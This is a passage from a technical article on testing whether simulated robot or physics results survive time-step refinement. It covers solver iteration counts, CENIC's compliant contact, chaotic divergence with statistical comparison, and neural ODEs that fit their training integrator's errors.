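In position-based dynamics, a method common in games and animation, a material that the user meant to be soft becomes rigid as the step size h shrinks. The method moves bodies directly to reduce each violation of a constraint, and its stiffness setting is the fraction of the violation removed in each pass. With a setting of 0.1, ten passes leave 35 percent of the violation. If the user halves h and keeps ten passes per step, the simulator makes 20 passes in the same simulated time and leaves 12 percent. A later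 version, extended position-based dynamics, avoids this by including the step size and a physical stiffness in the calculation.

A constraint that stiffens as h shrinks can still have a sensible limit. In CENIC, the error-controlled integrator described by Kurtz and Castro, the stiffness of a joint constraint is deliberately proportional to 1/h². The user wants a hinge whose two halves never separate, and the spring only approximates this, so the hinge approaches the one in the user's model as the step shrinks. With fixed ERP and CFM, however, shrinking the step makes the contact stiffer than the floor the user started with, and it approaches rigid frictional contact, which may have several solutions.

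### Solving effort that grows with the number of steps

ODE's faster solver, QuickStep, performs 20 iterations per step by default. A simulated second therefore takes 2,000 iterations at h = 10 milliseconds and 20,000 at 1 millisecond. If the outcome changes, the cause may be the extra iterations rather than the smaller step.

Consider a box resting on the ground. In each step, gravity adds gh to its downward speed, and the solver has to find the contact force that cancels this speed. Suppose the solver starts from zero force each time and each iteration removes only 1 percent of the remaining error. Iterative solvers can be this slow when heavy bodies press on light ones. After 20 iterations, 82 percent of the downward speed remains, and gravity adds more in the next step. The box ends up sinking at a steady speed of

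gh · r/(1 − r)

where r is the fraction of the speed that the solver leaves in each step.

| Physics step h | Iterations per step | Iterations per second | Sinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 20 | 2,000 | 44 cm/s |
| 1 ms | 20 | 20,000 | 4.4 cm/s |
| 1 ms | 2 | 2,000 | 48 cm/s |
| 10 ms | 200 | 20,000 | 1.5 cm/s |

Real engines also push overlapping bodies apart, which would stop the sinking at some depth, but the comparison still illustrates the problem. In the first two rows, a step ten times smaller gives an error ten times smaller, as it would with a first-order integrator. In the third row, the total number of iterations stays the same, and the smaller step doesn't reduce the error. In the fourth, the original step gets the extra iterations, and the error is even smaller.

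The box has a correct limit, since its sinking speed goes to zero as h shrinks. A fixed iteration count mainly makes it hard to tell what caused a change in the results, which is one reason to tighten the solver before refining h. It can do more harm when several impacts happen at once, because an unfinished solve may be biased toward one order of impacts at one step size and another order at the next, so the results can keep switching.

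ODE's manual says that its QuickStep solver can be inaccurate for a robot standing on several legs, and that extra iterations may help only a little. Other solvers need far fewer iterations. MuJoCo's manual recommends a Newton solver that usually takes about five and rarely more than 20, and suggests a tolerance of around 10⁻¹⁰. If a solver reaches a tolerance that tight in every step, raising the iteration limit no longer affects the result.

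### How compliant contact restores a limit

Engineering software has a remedy for all three problems. Kurtz and Castro write that commercial packages for designing machines generally use compliant contact and smoothed friction. The contact force is then a continuous function of the positions and velocities, and the simulation solves an ordinary differential equation like the ones for the motor and the spring. With a fixed starting state and reasonably smooth forces, such an equation has one solution, and a suitable integrator converges to it.

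In the model used by CENIC, the simplest contact pushes back with a force proportional to the overlap, adjusted for damping. When the coefficients of static and sliding friction are equal, the friction force is

μN · v/√(v² + vₛ²)

where v is the sliding speed and vₛ is a small constant. At speeds well above vₛ this is almost exactly Coulomb's μN. As v falls to zero, the force also falls smoothly to zero instead of changing direction suddenly.

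Stewart objects to this kind of smoothing in his review. With smoothed friction, a block on a gentle slope must creep downhill, because the friction is zero when the block isn't moving, but experiments with dry friction show little or no creep. He also argues that smoothing offers little numerical advantage, since it makes the equation stiff, meaning that some of its forces change much faster than the overall motion.

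The block's creep speed is proportional to vₛ, and is 0.58vₛ on a slope where the block needs half the available friction. With CENIC's default vₛ of 0.1 millimeters per second, the block creeps about 3.5 millimeters per minute, which hardly matters for a robot's gait. With the 10 centimeters per second that Kurtz and Castro cite for the commercial package MSC Adams, it slides at 5.8 centimeters per second. An optimizer could exploit that much slipping, and shrinking the time step would not remove it, because the slipping is part of the equations.

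The equation becomes harder to solve as vₛ gets smaller and the contact gets stiffer. A 1-kilogram body bouncing on a surface with a contact stiffness of 10⁷ newtons per meter, which Kurtz and Castro give as roughly the stiffness of steel, touches the surface for about one millisecond. Ordinary error-controlled integrators have to take many small steps to follow such contacts, so robotics researchers rarely use these integrators.

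### How CENIC takes a step

CENIC makes larger steps possible by solving for the contact forces and the new velocities together. Each attempted step has four stages.

1. CENIC approximates the robot's controller, and any other system attached to the simulation, by a linear formula. This lets it account for how the motors' forces will change during the step.
2. It writes the velocities at the end of the step as the minimum of a convex function. Such a function is bowl-shaped and has a single lowest point here, so Newton's method can find it whatever the step size. To make the function convex, CENIC calculates the friction limit from the normal force at the start of the step instead of the end.
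3. It applies step doubling, which takes three solves: one for the full step and one for each half step.
4. It uses the largest difference in position as the error estimate, after scaling the coordinates so that lengths and angles are comparable. If the estimate is within the tolerance, CENIC keeps the result of the two half steps.

After each attempt, CENIC calculates a new step size with the usual rule for step doubling and multiplies it by 0.9 for safety. The step can grow by a factor of at most five at a time, and it stays the same when the suggested change is small.

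The three solves are similar, so CENIC can use the result of one as a starting guess for the next. It also needs only two checks per step to find which surfaces are touching, whereas conventional implicit integrators check at every solver iteration. In a test that dropped 20 hard spheres and cubes into a bin, CENIC was the only error-controlled integrator tested that ran faster than real time.

### What CENIC guarantees

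Convexity guarantees that the solver converges at every step, so CENIC shortens steps only to improve accuracy. CENIC is also guaranteed to be consistent, meaning that the approximations in the first two stages disappear as the step shrinks. Tightening the tolerance therefore brings the simulation closer to the true motion of the compliant model. Contact stiffness and vₛ stay fixed throughout, unlike the stiffness in the ODE example. The friction calculation also avoids an error in some other convex simulators that makes sliding bodies hover above the ground at any step size.

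Neither guarantee makes a single run at a loose tolerance accurate. Kurtz and Castro recommend a tolerance of about 10⁻³ for interactive work, based on experience. One of their tests shows why keeping the error of each step small may not be enough. A gripper held a small peg between two fingers while it slid down and hit the ground. With CENIC at 10⁻³, the contact forces were smooth and the gripper kept hold of the peg. With a third-order Runge-Kutta integrator at the same tolerance, the positions looked accurate for a while, but the forces were noisy and the gripper eventually dropped the peg.

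CENIC measures error using positions alone, not velocities. When a ball hits a table at 4 meters per second and bounces without losing speed, two simulations might place the impact 0.1 milliseconds apart. During that time one ball is falling and the other is rising, so their velocities differ by 8 meters per second, but their positions never differ by more than 0.8 millimeters. An integrator that limited the velocity error would take tiny steps around every impact. Kurtz and Castro found that leaving velocities out made CENIC at least ten times faster in scenes with many contacts.

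That is a sensible choice if the outcome is the distance a robot walked, but it is riskier if the outcome depends on forces or speeds, such as a penalty for hard landings. In another test, a box on an oscillating conveyor belt alternated between sticking and sliding. The simulation showed the box catching on the belt at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, but needed 10⁻⁸ to capture the sudden change in force as the box stopped sliding. This is another reason to compare the outcome itself at several tolerances.

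The same choice helps explain how CENIC can simulate extremely stiff contacts. When Kurtz and Castro raised the contact stiffness in the bin test from 100 to 10¹⁶ newtons per meter, the number of steps for ten simulated seconds rose only from 585 to 2,140. At the highest stiffness, the average step was 4.7 milliseconds, while a 1-kilogram body would touch the surface for about 30 nanoseconds. CENIC must have stepped over these impacts without resolving the rise and fall of the force.

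This is harmless for a single ball, but when two corners land almost together, the convex solve may determine the result instead of the compliant model. The full step and the half steps could both give the same result, which would leave the error estimate small. Convergence is still guaranteed, but getting the order of impacts right could require a tolerance much tighter than 10⁻³.

At loose tolerances, CENIC can also let thin objects pass into each other, as in the dish-rack experiment. Its guarantees require contact forces that vary continuously with the state. Kurtz and Castro state that this condition holds for smooth shapes such as spheres when the model uses single contact points, and for any shape when it spreads the pressure over a contact area. Their bin test used single contact points with cubes, so it appears to fall outside these conditions.

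Speed still limits CENIC's use for training. All its published results were computed on a single CPU thread, while the GPU simulators it was compared with are built to run many scenes in parallel. Speed matters much less for a refinement test, which needs only a few runs.

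## What can the test show when small errors grow exponentially?

In chaotic motion, two almost identical states move apart exponentially, although the motion as a whole stays within bounds. If the equations are smooth, the simulation still converges as the time step shrinks, unlike in some of the contact models described above. But getting close to the limit over ten seconds may take steps far smaller than any computer can use. A replay can then end differently at every step size, whether or not the optimizer exploited anything. The researcher can still compare the statistics of many runs, or compare short stretches of a single run. Astronomers and climate scientists have tested both approaches.

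### How much time a smaller step buys

After t seconds, the error in a chaotic simulation is about

error ≈ C · hᵖ · e^(λt)

Here C depends on the system and the integrator, p is the order of accuracy, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow. The formula holds only while the error is small. Eventually the two runs differ as much as two unrelated runs would.

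If δ is the largest acceptable error, the simulation reaches it at time

T = (1/λ) · ln(δ/(C · hᵖ))

Halving the time step h multiplies the fraction by 2ᵖ, which adds (p ln 2)/λ to T. Every halving adds the same amount of time but doubles the computation.

Suppose λ is 5 per second, roughly the rate at which a 40-centimeter pendulum balanced upright falls away from the vertical. A small difference then doubles every 0.14 seconds. With a first-order method, halving h halves the error, but the error grows back to its old size in 0.14 seconds.

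| Order p | Extra agreement per halving | Halvings for ten more seconds | Final step, starting from 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 s | 72 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ s |
| 2 | 0.28 s | 36 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ s |
| 4 | 0.55 s | 18 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ s |

An ordinary refinement test halves the time step about three times. If the first-order run at the original step stays within a centimeter of the true motion for 0.9 seconds, the run at one-eighth of that step does so for 1.3 seconds.

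*Time-step sensitivity of nonlinear atmospheric models* (Teixeira, Reynolds and Judd, 2005), a conference abstract that preceded the full 2007 paper, reports that the separation time followed a logarithmic rule of this kind in three models. They ranged in complexity from the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, to a global weather prediction system.

*On the reliability of computed chaotic solutions of nonlinear differential equations* (Liao, 2009) describes runs of the Lorenz equations that used a second-order method with steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 time units. The run with the largest step separated from the other two after about 5 time units, and those two separated from each other after about 10. This gain of about 5 time units agrees with the formula. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is about 0.906 for the Lorenz equations, so a step ten times smaller should add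 2 · ln 10/0.906, or about 5.1 time units.

### Why rounding error ends the attempt sooner

Rounding errors grow at the same rate, and a smaller step does not reduce them. In double precision, a position near one meter has a rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶ meters. With λ at 5 per second, this error reaches a centimeter in about 6.4 seconds, even with a perfect integrator. In single precision it takes about 2.4 seconds. The ten extra seconds in the table are therefore not achievable in ordinary arithmetic.

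Very small steps can make the result worse, because the simulator rounds more often. In *On the Reliability of N-body Simulations*, Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2014) simulated a classic problem of three stars moving under gravity and found that reducing the step size below a certain point took their double-precision result further from the accurate solution.

The remedy is to carry more digits. Wang and Li (2014), in *On the relation between reliable computation time, float-point precision and the Lyapunov exponent*, show that each extra decimal digit keeps the computed solution reliable for a further ln 10/λ, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. For the Lorenz equations, this is about 2.5 time units per digit, and a double-precision solution stays reliable for about 35 time units.

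*On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaos of Lorenz equation* (2013) reports a supercomputer calculation that reliably simulated the Lorenz equation for 10,000 time units. According to *Influence of round-off errors on the reliability of numerical simulations* (2017), this required 4,180-digit numbers and a 3,500th-order method. The result supports Lorenz's view that numerical solutions can converge to a true chaotic solution over any finite time. But the method relies on smooth equations, so it would not suit a robot whose feet repeatedly strike the ground.

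### How an honest motion can fail a replay

A walking robot without the feedback that keeps it upright behaves much like the balanced pendulum, so it may fall within a second or two in a replay at h/8 even if its gait is sound. A robot tumbling down a staircase has a similar problem, because each impact with an edge can turn a small difference in position into a larger difference in direction.

A mismatch in the replay therefore does not prove an exploit. To interpret the mismatch, the researcher can replay the same commands at the original step with the starting position shifted by a micrometer. If these replays fail about as soon as the refined one, the refined replay's failure shows only that the motion is sensitive to small changes.

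A closed-loop rerun often avoids the problem, because a good controller shrinks small differences. For a steady gait, the results can converge over a run of any length. But the robot may take different steps to cover the same distance, so the rerun does not show whether a particular leap in the original run was real.

Some tasks remain chaotic even with feedback. A robot that stirs a bin of loose parts will leave them in a different arrangement each time, however good its controller is. Each closed-loop rerun samples one of many possible outcomes, so a single rerun at each step size shows little about the effect of the step size.

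### Comparing many runs

When small errors grow exponentially, the researcher can run the controller from several hundred slightly different starting states at each step size h and compare the distributions of outcomes. Statistical convergence means that these distributions approach a limit as h shrinks, even though no single run appears to.

The comparison should begin with a new set of runs at the original step, because the optimizer's reported score may have been lucky. Suppose a gait covered 12 meters in training but averages 9 meters from perturbed starts, both at the original step and at h/4. Then there is no sign of a discretization exploit. The other 3 meters came from selecting a lucky run, which can happen even in an exact simulator.

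Boekholt and Portegies Zwart tested whether the statistics of inaccurate chaotic runs can be trusted. They simulated three stars that interact until one escapes and the other two remain as a pair. They generated 10,000 random starts for each of four types of system and ran each start in both a conventional fourth-order integrator in double precision and a program called Brutus. Brutus repeated the calculation with tighter tolerances and more digits until at least the first three decimal places of every position and velocity stopped changing. Some systems required a tolerance of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and their final runs took days.

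On average, at least half of the conventional runs diverged from the converged solution. But when the step was small enough, the two programs gave statistically indistinguishable distributions for the escaping star's speed, its escape time, and the size and shape of the remaining pair's orbit. The errors of the diverged runs were centered on zero. Among runs that had not diverged much, however, the integrator's tendency to gain or lose energy affected the statistics.

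The study excluded systems that had not broken up after about 180 crossing times (a crossing time is roughly how long a star takes to cross the system). These made up about 40 percent of one type and 10 percent of another, so the agreement may not extend to the longest-lived systems. A later study, *Are long-term N-body simulations reliable?*, followed a three-body planetary system for about 200 e-folding times (an e-folding time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e). It found that "improved" integrators did not give more accurate statistics.

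Boekholt and Portegies Zwart's result depends on excluding runs with large energy errors. In some systems, a few runs with errors above 10 percent biased the average size of the pair's orbit, and the bias disappeared when those runs were excluded. An optimizer rewarded for speed would tend to choose such runs, so the researcher should check the energy of the original run directly, by comparing its change with the work done by the motors and the losses to friction and impacts. This check works even in a chaotic system because it needs no second trajectory. However, a run can pass it and still have an inaccurate trajectory. In a simulated cluster of 16 stars, the solutions began to converge only when energy was conserved to about one part in 10³⁴.

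### When the statistics also depend on the step

Other researchers doubt that statistics can be trusted in general. Yao's *Computed Chaos or Numerical Errors* reports that statistical properties of the Lorenz equations also depend strongly on the time step. Teixeira and colleagues found large differences at settings where the Lorenz motion is not fully chaotic. Liao recounts that at one setting, the run with a step of 0.01 came to rest at one point, while those with steps of 0.001 and 0.0001 came to rest at another. At a second setting, the run with a step of 0.001 stayed chaotic, while the other two came to rest.

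Liao objects that the three runs had already separated within 15 time units, so nothing after that point is evidence about the equations. This objection is fair when comparing single runs, but weaker when comparing how often each ending occurs over many starts.

After the runs separate, the one with the smallest time step is not necessarily the most accurate. Yao and Hughes (2007) argue this in *Comment on "Time Step Sensitivity of Nonlinear Atmospheric Models"*. They say that errors in the Lorenz equations also grow in sudden bursts, when a simulated path crosses a boundary that the true path cannot cross, and that a smaller step does not always make such a crossing less likely.

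Teixeira, Reynolds and Judd published a reply in February 2008. *Short-term time step convergence in a climate model* (Wan et al., 2015) calls the smallest-step run a good proxy for the true solution, citing both the original paper and later work by Teixeira's group from 2008. It adds that converging toward this run is necessary but not sufficient for converging toward the truth. For a robot, the smallest-step run is a reasonable reference until the trajectories separate, after which it is just one more sample.

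Distributions also need a small enough step. Liao describes another three-variable model, which Lorenz simulated with a first-order method. As the step shrank, the simulated motion switched repeatedly between chaotic and periodic. It took a sixth-order method to nearly eliminate the false periodic motion. Results at two step sizes could therefore agree by accident, which is a reason to use at least three.

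In climate models, a change in the averages can reveal real numerical error. Santos, Bretherton and Caldwell's *Cloud Process Coupling and Time Integration in the E3SM Atmosphere Model* reports that cutting the time step to 10 seconds greatly weakened the simulated effect of clouds on the planet's energy balance. Science of Doom's *Models On and Off the Catwalk Part Eight* (2018) quotes a 2003 study of a simulated planet covered entirely by water. With smaller steps, the average rainfall formed a single peak at the equator, but the peak kept growing as the step shrank, down to the smallest step tried.

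### What averages can hide

Averages can hide an exploit that depends on a rare event. A robot might usually cover 5 meters but, in one start out of 200, sink into the floor and be thrown 50 meters. A set of 100 runs would have about a 61 percent chance of containing no throws. Even with unlimited runs, removing the throws would lower the average by only about 22 centimeters.

An optimizer trained from one fixed start may have found the exact timing that produces the throw every time. Perturbing the start then destroys the exploit at both the original and the smaller time step, so the two score distributions look alike. The researcher learns that the score depended on the exact start, but not that a numerical error produced it. Recording the highest speed and the largest unexplained energy gain in every run, including the original, makes such a throw easier to find.

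### Comparing short windows

The researcher can instead compare short windows that end before the trajectories have time to separate. For a ten-second run, the researcher could save the complete state every 0.2 seconds and simulate the next 0.2 seconds from each saved state at both h and h/8. If λ is 5 per second, an error at the start of a window grows by a factor of only 2.7 by the end. If the robot gains 2 joules in one window at the original step and none at the smaller step, the researcher also knows when the false gain occurred.

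Short windows do not show how the whole run would have ended. A false gain of only 0.1 percent per window also adds up to 5 percent over 50 windows, so the researcher should total the gains and losses as well as look for large ones. Each window also starts from a state that the original simulation produced. If a foot is already deep in the floor, the simulator will push it out at either step size, and the comparison may miss the error that put it there.

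*A new and inexpensive non-bit-for-bit solution reproducibility test* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a test that uses short simulations to check whether changes to a climate model's code, settings or computer have altered its results. An older test added random temperature differences of about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees and tracked their growth, but the differences grew too quickly in the newer model for this to work.

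A programmer could remove some of the causes of that growth. The model seeded a random number generator with the last digits of the air pressure, so a rounding error could change the random numbers. In one comparison with one-second steps, calculating radiation only once, at the start, reduced the differences by a factor of about 1,000. A robot simulator with a similar feature could make the robot's motion appear far more chaotic than it is.

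Wan and colleagues ran the trusted model for several minutes of simulated time from 12 different initial conditions, using time steps of one and two seconds. The difference between these runs measured the model's normal sensitivity to the time step. They then ran the changed model with two-second steps, and it failed the test if its results were significantly further from the trusted one-second runs than the trusted two-second runs were.

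They knew what result to expect in 15 of their 16 trials, and the test gave that result in all 15. It passed three harmless changes and failed an aggressive compiler setting and 11 changes to the model's parameters. One of the 11 was a 10 percent change in a diffusion setting, which an earlier test based on global annual averages had not identified as changing the climate. Zhang, Wan and colleagues later used the same idea in *Convergence-based Solution Correctness Testing* to check new software and hardware.

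The test worked even though the model converged slowly. Its error shrank as h^0.4, where h is the time step, instead of the expected h^1, so halving the step removed only about 24 percent of the error. A robotics researcher could use the same method by measuring how much refining the step changes short windows of a conventional gait, then repeating the measurement on the optimized gait. A much larger change in the optimized gait would be a warning sign that the optimizer has exploited the simulator, even if neither gait converges over a full run.

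The climate test cannot detect faults in quantities that the model calculates only for output, because those quantities never affect the simulated weather. A robot's score is often calculated only for output too, so the researcher has to compare the score as well as the motion in each window.

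## Does the test work on models learned from data?

A refinement test works on a learned model if the model outputs a rate of change, because an integrator can then use steps of any size. But the result has to be interpreted differently, because training can fit the model to the integrator's errors. Smaller steps then make the predictions worse, whereas in a simulator built on known equations they bring the results closer to what those equations imply.

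A model of this kind is a neural differential equation, or neural ODE. A neural network N replaces the formula for the forces, so that dx/dt = N(x), and an ordinary integrator computes the motion from this rate of change. During training, the integrator starts from a recorded state and predicts the next one, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the prediction's error. Because training compares only the integrator's output with the recording, a wrong rate of change still gives a perfect match if its error cancels the integrator's.

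*Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows* (Onken and Ruthotto, 2020) describes this training as an optimal control problem in which the network's weights are the controls. The training can therefore fail in the same way as the zero-cost control example, where the optimizer solved the discretized problem instead of the original one.

### How training cancels the integrator's errors

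In *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022) trained two networks on exact states of the frictionless oscillator from the earlier worked example, recorded every 0.1 seconds. They trained one network through explicit Euler and the other through a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method. Each network only multiplied the state by a matrix, so it could have represented the true equations exactly.

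The Euler-trained network did not learn the true equations. Its predictions are perfect only if x + 0.1 · N(x) equals the true state 0.1 seconds later. Solving for N gives an oscillator with friction, whose swings shrink at a rate of (1 − cos 0.1)/0.1, or about 0.05 per second. At this step size, the friction removes exactly as much energy as Euler's method adds.

The table gives the calculated energy after ten seconds as a multiple of the starting energy. The correct value is 1.

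| Physics step h | Euler with the true equations | Euler with the learned equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.705 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 s | 1.648 | 0.606 |
| 0.025 s | 1.284 | 0.472 |
| 0.0125 s | 1.133 | 0.417 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.368 |

The learned equations are perfect at the time step used in training, but they lose 63 percent of the energy as the step approaches zero. Convergence alone would not reveal this problem, because both columns converge smoothly.

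For the Runge-Kutta-trained network, the same calculation gives no comparable friction and a frequency wrong by less than one part in a million. Krishnapriyan and colleagues prove for a simple linear equation that the error built into the learned rate is at most proportional to the training step raised to the power p, where p is the integrator's order of accuracy. A researcher who has to use Euler can reduce the error by taking several steps between recorded states. Ten steps of 0.01 seconds would make the oscillator's false friction ten times weaker.

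### Comparing the limit with recorded data

Krishnapriyan and colleagues turned this into a test for learned models. If Δt is the step used in training, the model passes when

lim(h → 0) Error(h) ≲ Error(Δt)

Error(h) is the average distance between the model's predictions at time step h and a recording kept out of training. For a network trained at 0.1 seconds, the suggested steps range from 0.001 to 10 seconds. States are compared only at times that the tested steps reach exactly, and averaging over several starting points is recommended.

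The error only has to level off at about the value it had at the training step, or lower. It doesn't have to approach zero, since no network fits its data perfectly. How close is close enough is a matter of judgment, but the failures in their experiments were obvious, with errors orders of magnitude larger.

On the oscillator, the Euler-trained network had a very small error at a step of 0.1 seconds and a much larger error at even slightly longer or shorter steps. The error of the Runge-Kutta-trained network fell as the step shrank and then leveled off. The same difference appeared for a swinging pendulum, a predator-prey model, a stiff version of the pendulum and a fluid with rotating vortices. In the fluid example, where the training snapshots were 0.5 time units apart, the Runge-Kutta-trained model also gave accurate flow fields at a step of 0.25, but the Euler-trained model did not.

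The problem also occurs outside neural networks. Krishnapriyan and colleagues also used SINDy, a method that fits a short formula to estimated rates of change. The formula failed the test when they estimated the rates from the difference between neighboring states, which is Euler's rule rearranged, but passed when they used a fourth-order estimate.

A researcher can change the integrator instead of the step. Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues (2020) did this in *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* with networks trained on a pendulum. A network trained with the second-order midpoint method worked just as well in a fourth-order integrator, and at long steps its error was orders of magnitude smaller there. The Euler-trained network did not work in another integrator, and halving its step made its predictions drift from the true motion.

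Krishnapriyan and colleagues limited their test to systems that are not chaotic, do not diverge and are not extremely stiff. They also state that passing shows only that a model has learned some continuous dynamics, which may not be the true ones. In an extreme case, a network that always outputs a rate of zero passes, because it predicts that nothing ever moves and its error is therefore the same at every step size.

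### Classifiers that depend on a coarse step

Neural ODEs can also classify data, in which case they have no physical motion to imitate. The network moves each input through one unit of artificial time, and a simple classifier labels it by where it ends up. Training optimizes the network for accuracy, so evaluating the trained network with smaller time steps is a refinement test of an optimizer's choice.

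Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020), in *ResNet After All?*, ran this test on a large scale. They trained networks through Euler and a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method at many step sizes. They then tested each network at steps between half and twice its training step, and tested the Euler-trained networks with midpoint and Runge-Kutta integrators as well as Euler. The main experiments used CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and points arranged in concentric rings. Further experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST) and concentric spheres in up to 900 dimensions.

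When training and testing used the same step size, accuracy did not clearly depend on it, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed a problem. But networks trained at coarse steps lost accuracy sharply when a more accurate integrator replaced the original. Networks trained with steps below some critical size did not show this drop. The title refers to residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to its input, just as each Euler step does. A neural ODE that works at only one step size is in effect a residual network with a fixed number of layers.

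The failure is easiest to see when simulated paths cross. If an equation's rate depends only on the state, two true paths cannot cross, because at the crossing point they would have the same state and so the same future. Simulated paths can cross when the step is large. Suppose the learned rate is −1.5x and one Euler step covers the whole unit of time. A point at 1 moves to −0.5 and a point at −1 moves to 0.5, so they swap sides. With two half steps, they end at 0.0625 and −0.0625, on the sides where they started. A classifier that had learned to label the swapped points would get both wrong when the simulation used half steps.

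Ott and colleagues saw such crossings in a network trained on the rings with only two steps. The paths of points from different categories crossed, the classifier relied on this, and it could no longer separate the categories at four steps. But paths that don't cross at one step size may still cross at a smaller one. In one constructed example, paths did not cross at a step size of 1, crossed at 1/2, and did not cross at 1/32.

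A classifier can also depend on errors that build up gradually without any crossing. Ott and colleagues constructed a rotating flow in which Euler's method gets the speed of rotation wrong. At a step of about 0.003, the final positions fell into two groups that a straight line could separate, but at about 0.0003 no straight line could separate them.

Error control does not remove the problem if the tolerance is loose. Networks trained through error-controlled integrators showed the same drop when tested at tighter tolerances, except in one of the combinations tried, a fifth-order integrator on MNIST. The published averages include only runs in which training succeeded, but the supplement reports the other runs. The experiments used small, simple networks. Ott and colleagues expected larger ones to behave the same way but did not test them.

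### Changing the step during training

Nobody knows the critical step before training, and it can change as the network changes. Ott and colleagues therefore built a refinement test into the training process:

1. A standard formula chooses the first step size.
2. After every 50 training iterations, the program measures accuracy on one batch of data twice, once with the training integrator and once with a more accurate one.
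3. If the two accuracies differ by more than 10 percentage points, the program halves the step and continues training.
4. Otherwise it tries a step 10 percent longer, and keeps it if accuracy at the longer step stays within 10 points of the more accurate integrator's.

They compared this with a grid search, which trains separate networks at many fixed step sizes to find where the drop disappears. They measured computation by counting network evaluations in each training iteration, and Euler's method needs one evaluation per step.

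*When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the work, reported this comparison for four datasets. The final version kept two of them. The table's first two rows come from the final version and the last two from the first. For the grid search, the range gives the step counts on either side of the critical value.

| Dataset | Accuracy, grid search | Accuracy, adaptive step | Evaluations, grid search | Evaluations, adaptive step |
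|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric rings | 98.7 ± 1.0% | 98.9 ± 0.6% | 65–129 | 100.5 |
| CIFAR10 | 54.7 ± 0.3% | 55.0 ± 0.8% | 17–33 | 21.9 |
| Particle in three valleys | 79.0 ± 2.6% | 76.5 ± 1.6% | 33–65 | 43.3 |
| MNIST | 96.5 ± 0.2% | 95.6 ± 0.5% | 9–16 | 9.8 |

The adaptive method reached about the same accuracy without the grid search. The artificial ring problem needed much smaller steps than the photographs, so how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to its critical step.

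The step size never settled, because the program kept lengthening the step until the network adapted to its errors and failed the check. Each time, the program halved the step, and further training removed the network's dependence on those errors. After each halving, the program needs at least eight passed checks (400 training iterations) to exceed the old step size. Training could therefore stop just after the network has adapted to a coarse step, so the finished network should be tested separately. The threshold is also loose for CIFAR10, where a network could lose 9 of its 55 percentage points of accuracy and still pass.

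The third dataset in the table is further evidence that a model can pass the test without learning the true equation. Its labels come from an equation of motion for a particle that slides with friction until it rests in one of three valleys. In that equation, each valley has a resting point that attracts nearby particles. Ott and colleagues found no such resting points in the trained network, which only pushed the three categories toward different regions.

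### Training without an integrator

Farenga and Manzoni (2026), in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, proved that networks which tolerate finer steps do exist. Take a system with sufficiently smooth equations, a finite length of time and any desired accuracy. Their theorem states that some network and some threshold step exist for which a Runge-Kutta simulation stays within the desired accuracy at every step size below the threshold. The proof divides the error into two parts:

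total error ≤ error of the learned equations + C · hᵖ

The second part vanishes as h shrinks, but the first remains. The theorem does not show that training will find such a network, and the threshold depends on the network.

Farenga and Manzoni also propose a training method, Velocity Matching, that uses no integrator. It draws a straight line between each pair of consecutive recorded states, picks random points on the line, and trains the network to output the line's slope at those points. For the oscillator recorded every 0.1 seconds, the best possible fit by this method has no false friction and a frequency correct to within one part in a million.

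They tested it on a spinning rigid body, an oscillator that settles into a steady cycle and a self-propelled particle. They simulated each trained model with three integrators, at time steps from 0.0001 to well beyond the training step. With Velocity Matching, the error followed that of the true equations at long steps, then leveled off as the step shrank, at a value that didn't depend on the integrator. Models trained to predict recorded states through Euler's method were accurate only with Euler and only at the training step. Those models also lost about 15 percent of the rigid body's energy, which should have stayed constant.

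All the competing models were trained through explicit Euler, the method most likely to fail, so the experiment does not show whether Velocity Matching is better than training through a Runge-Kutta method. Velocity Matching's performance on noisy recordings is also largely unexplored. Noise could be a serious problem, because dividing a small difference between two noisy states by a short time interval magnifies the error.

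Farenga and Manzoni also looked at chaotic systems, which the earlier test excluded. The Lorenz equations have two resting points that the true motion circles but never settles at. With recordings 0.02 time units apart, the Euler-trained models made a resting point stable, and the simulated motion stopped there. Velocity Matching preserved the chaotic motion. When comparing individual trajectories isn't useful, it is still useful to check whether a learned model has the right resting points and whether they attract or repel.

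Farenga and Manzoni report that Lu and Tsai traced false damping in learned models to the integrator used in training, in a 2026 analysis. They also report that Hou and colleagues trained on the slopes of smooth curves through the data that same year and obtained models that were less sensitive to the time step.

### Testing a behavior found in a learned simulator

If a behavior found by an optimizer inside a neural ODE fails when the researcher refines the step, the original result may still have been right, whereas the same failure with known equations would be evidence of an exploit. For example, an Euler-trained model of the oscillator correctly predicts that the swing will keep its energy, but only at its training step. A refinement test would reject this correct prediction because the model loses 63 percent of the energy as the step approaches zero.

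The researcher should therefore test the model before the behavior, by running it at several step sizes and comparing the results with recordings not used in training. If the model fails this test, rerunning the behavior at smaller steps gives little evidence about whether the optimizer exploited anything. The model should then be retrained with smaller steps or a higher-order integrator. Onken and Ruthotto also stress training with small enough steps when a model must run backward in time as well as forward, because with too coarse a step the backward run may not recover the starting point.

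If the model passes on recordings, the researcher can rerun the optimized behavior with smaller time steps, keeping the control period fixed. A large change in the outcome suggests that the behavior has reached states where the model's predictions still depend on the step size. If the outcome barely changes, it does follow from the learned equations, but those equations may be wrong in the states the behavior reached. In the legged-robot study described earlier, the optimized controllers moved far outside the training data, and smaller steps would not have supplied the missing data.

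### Models that predict only the next frame

Many learned simulators have no rate of change to integrate. They take the present state or video frame, usually with an action, and output the next one at a fixed interval:

xₙ₊₁ = G(xₙ)

Krishnapriyan and colleagues point out that a model like this does not learn a continuous function of time. A refinement test needs a prediction for half the interval, which G does not provide.

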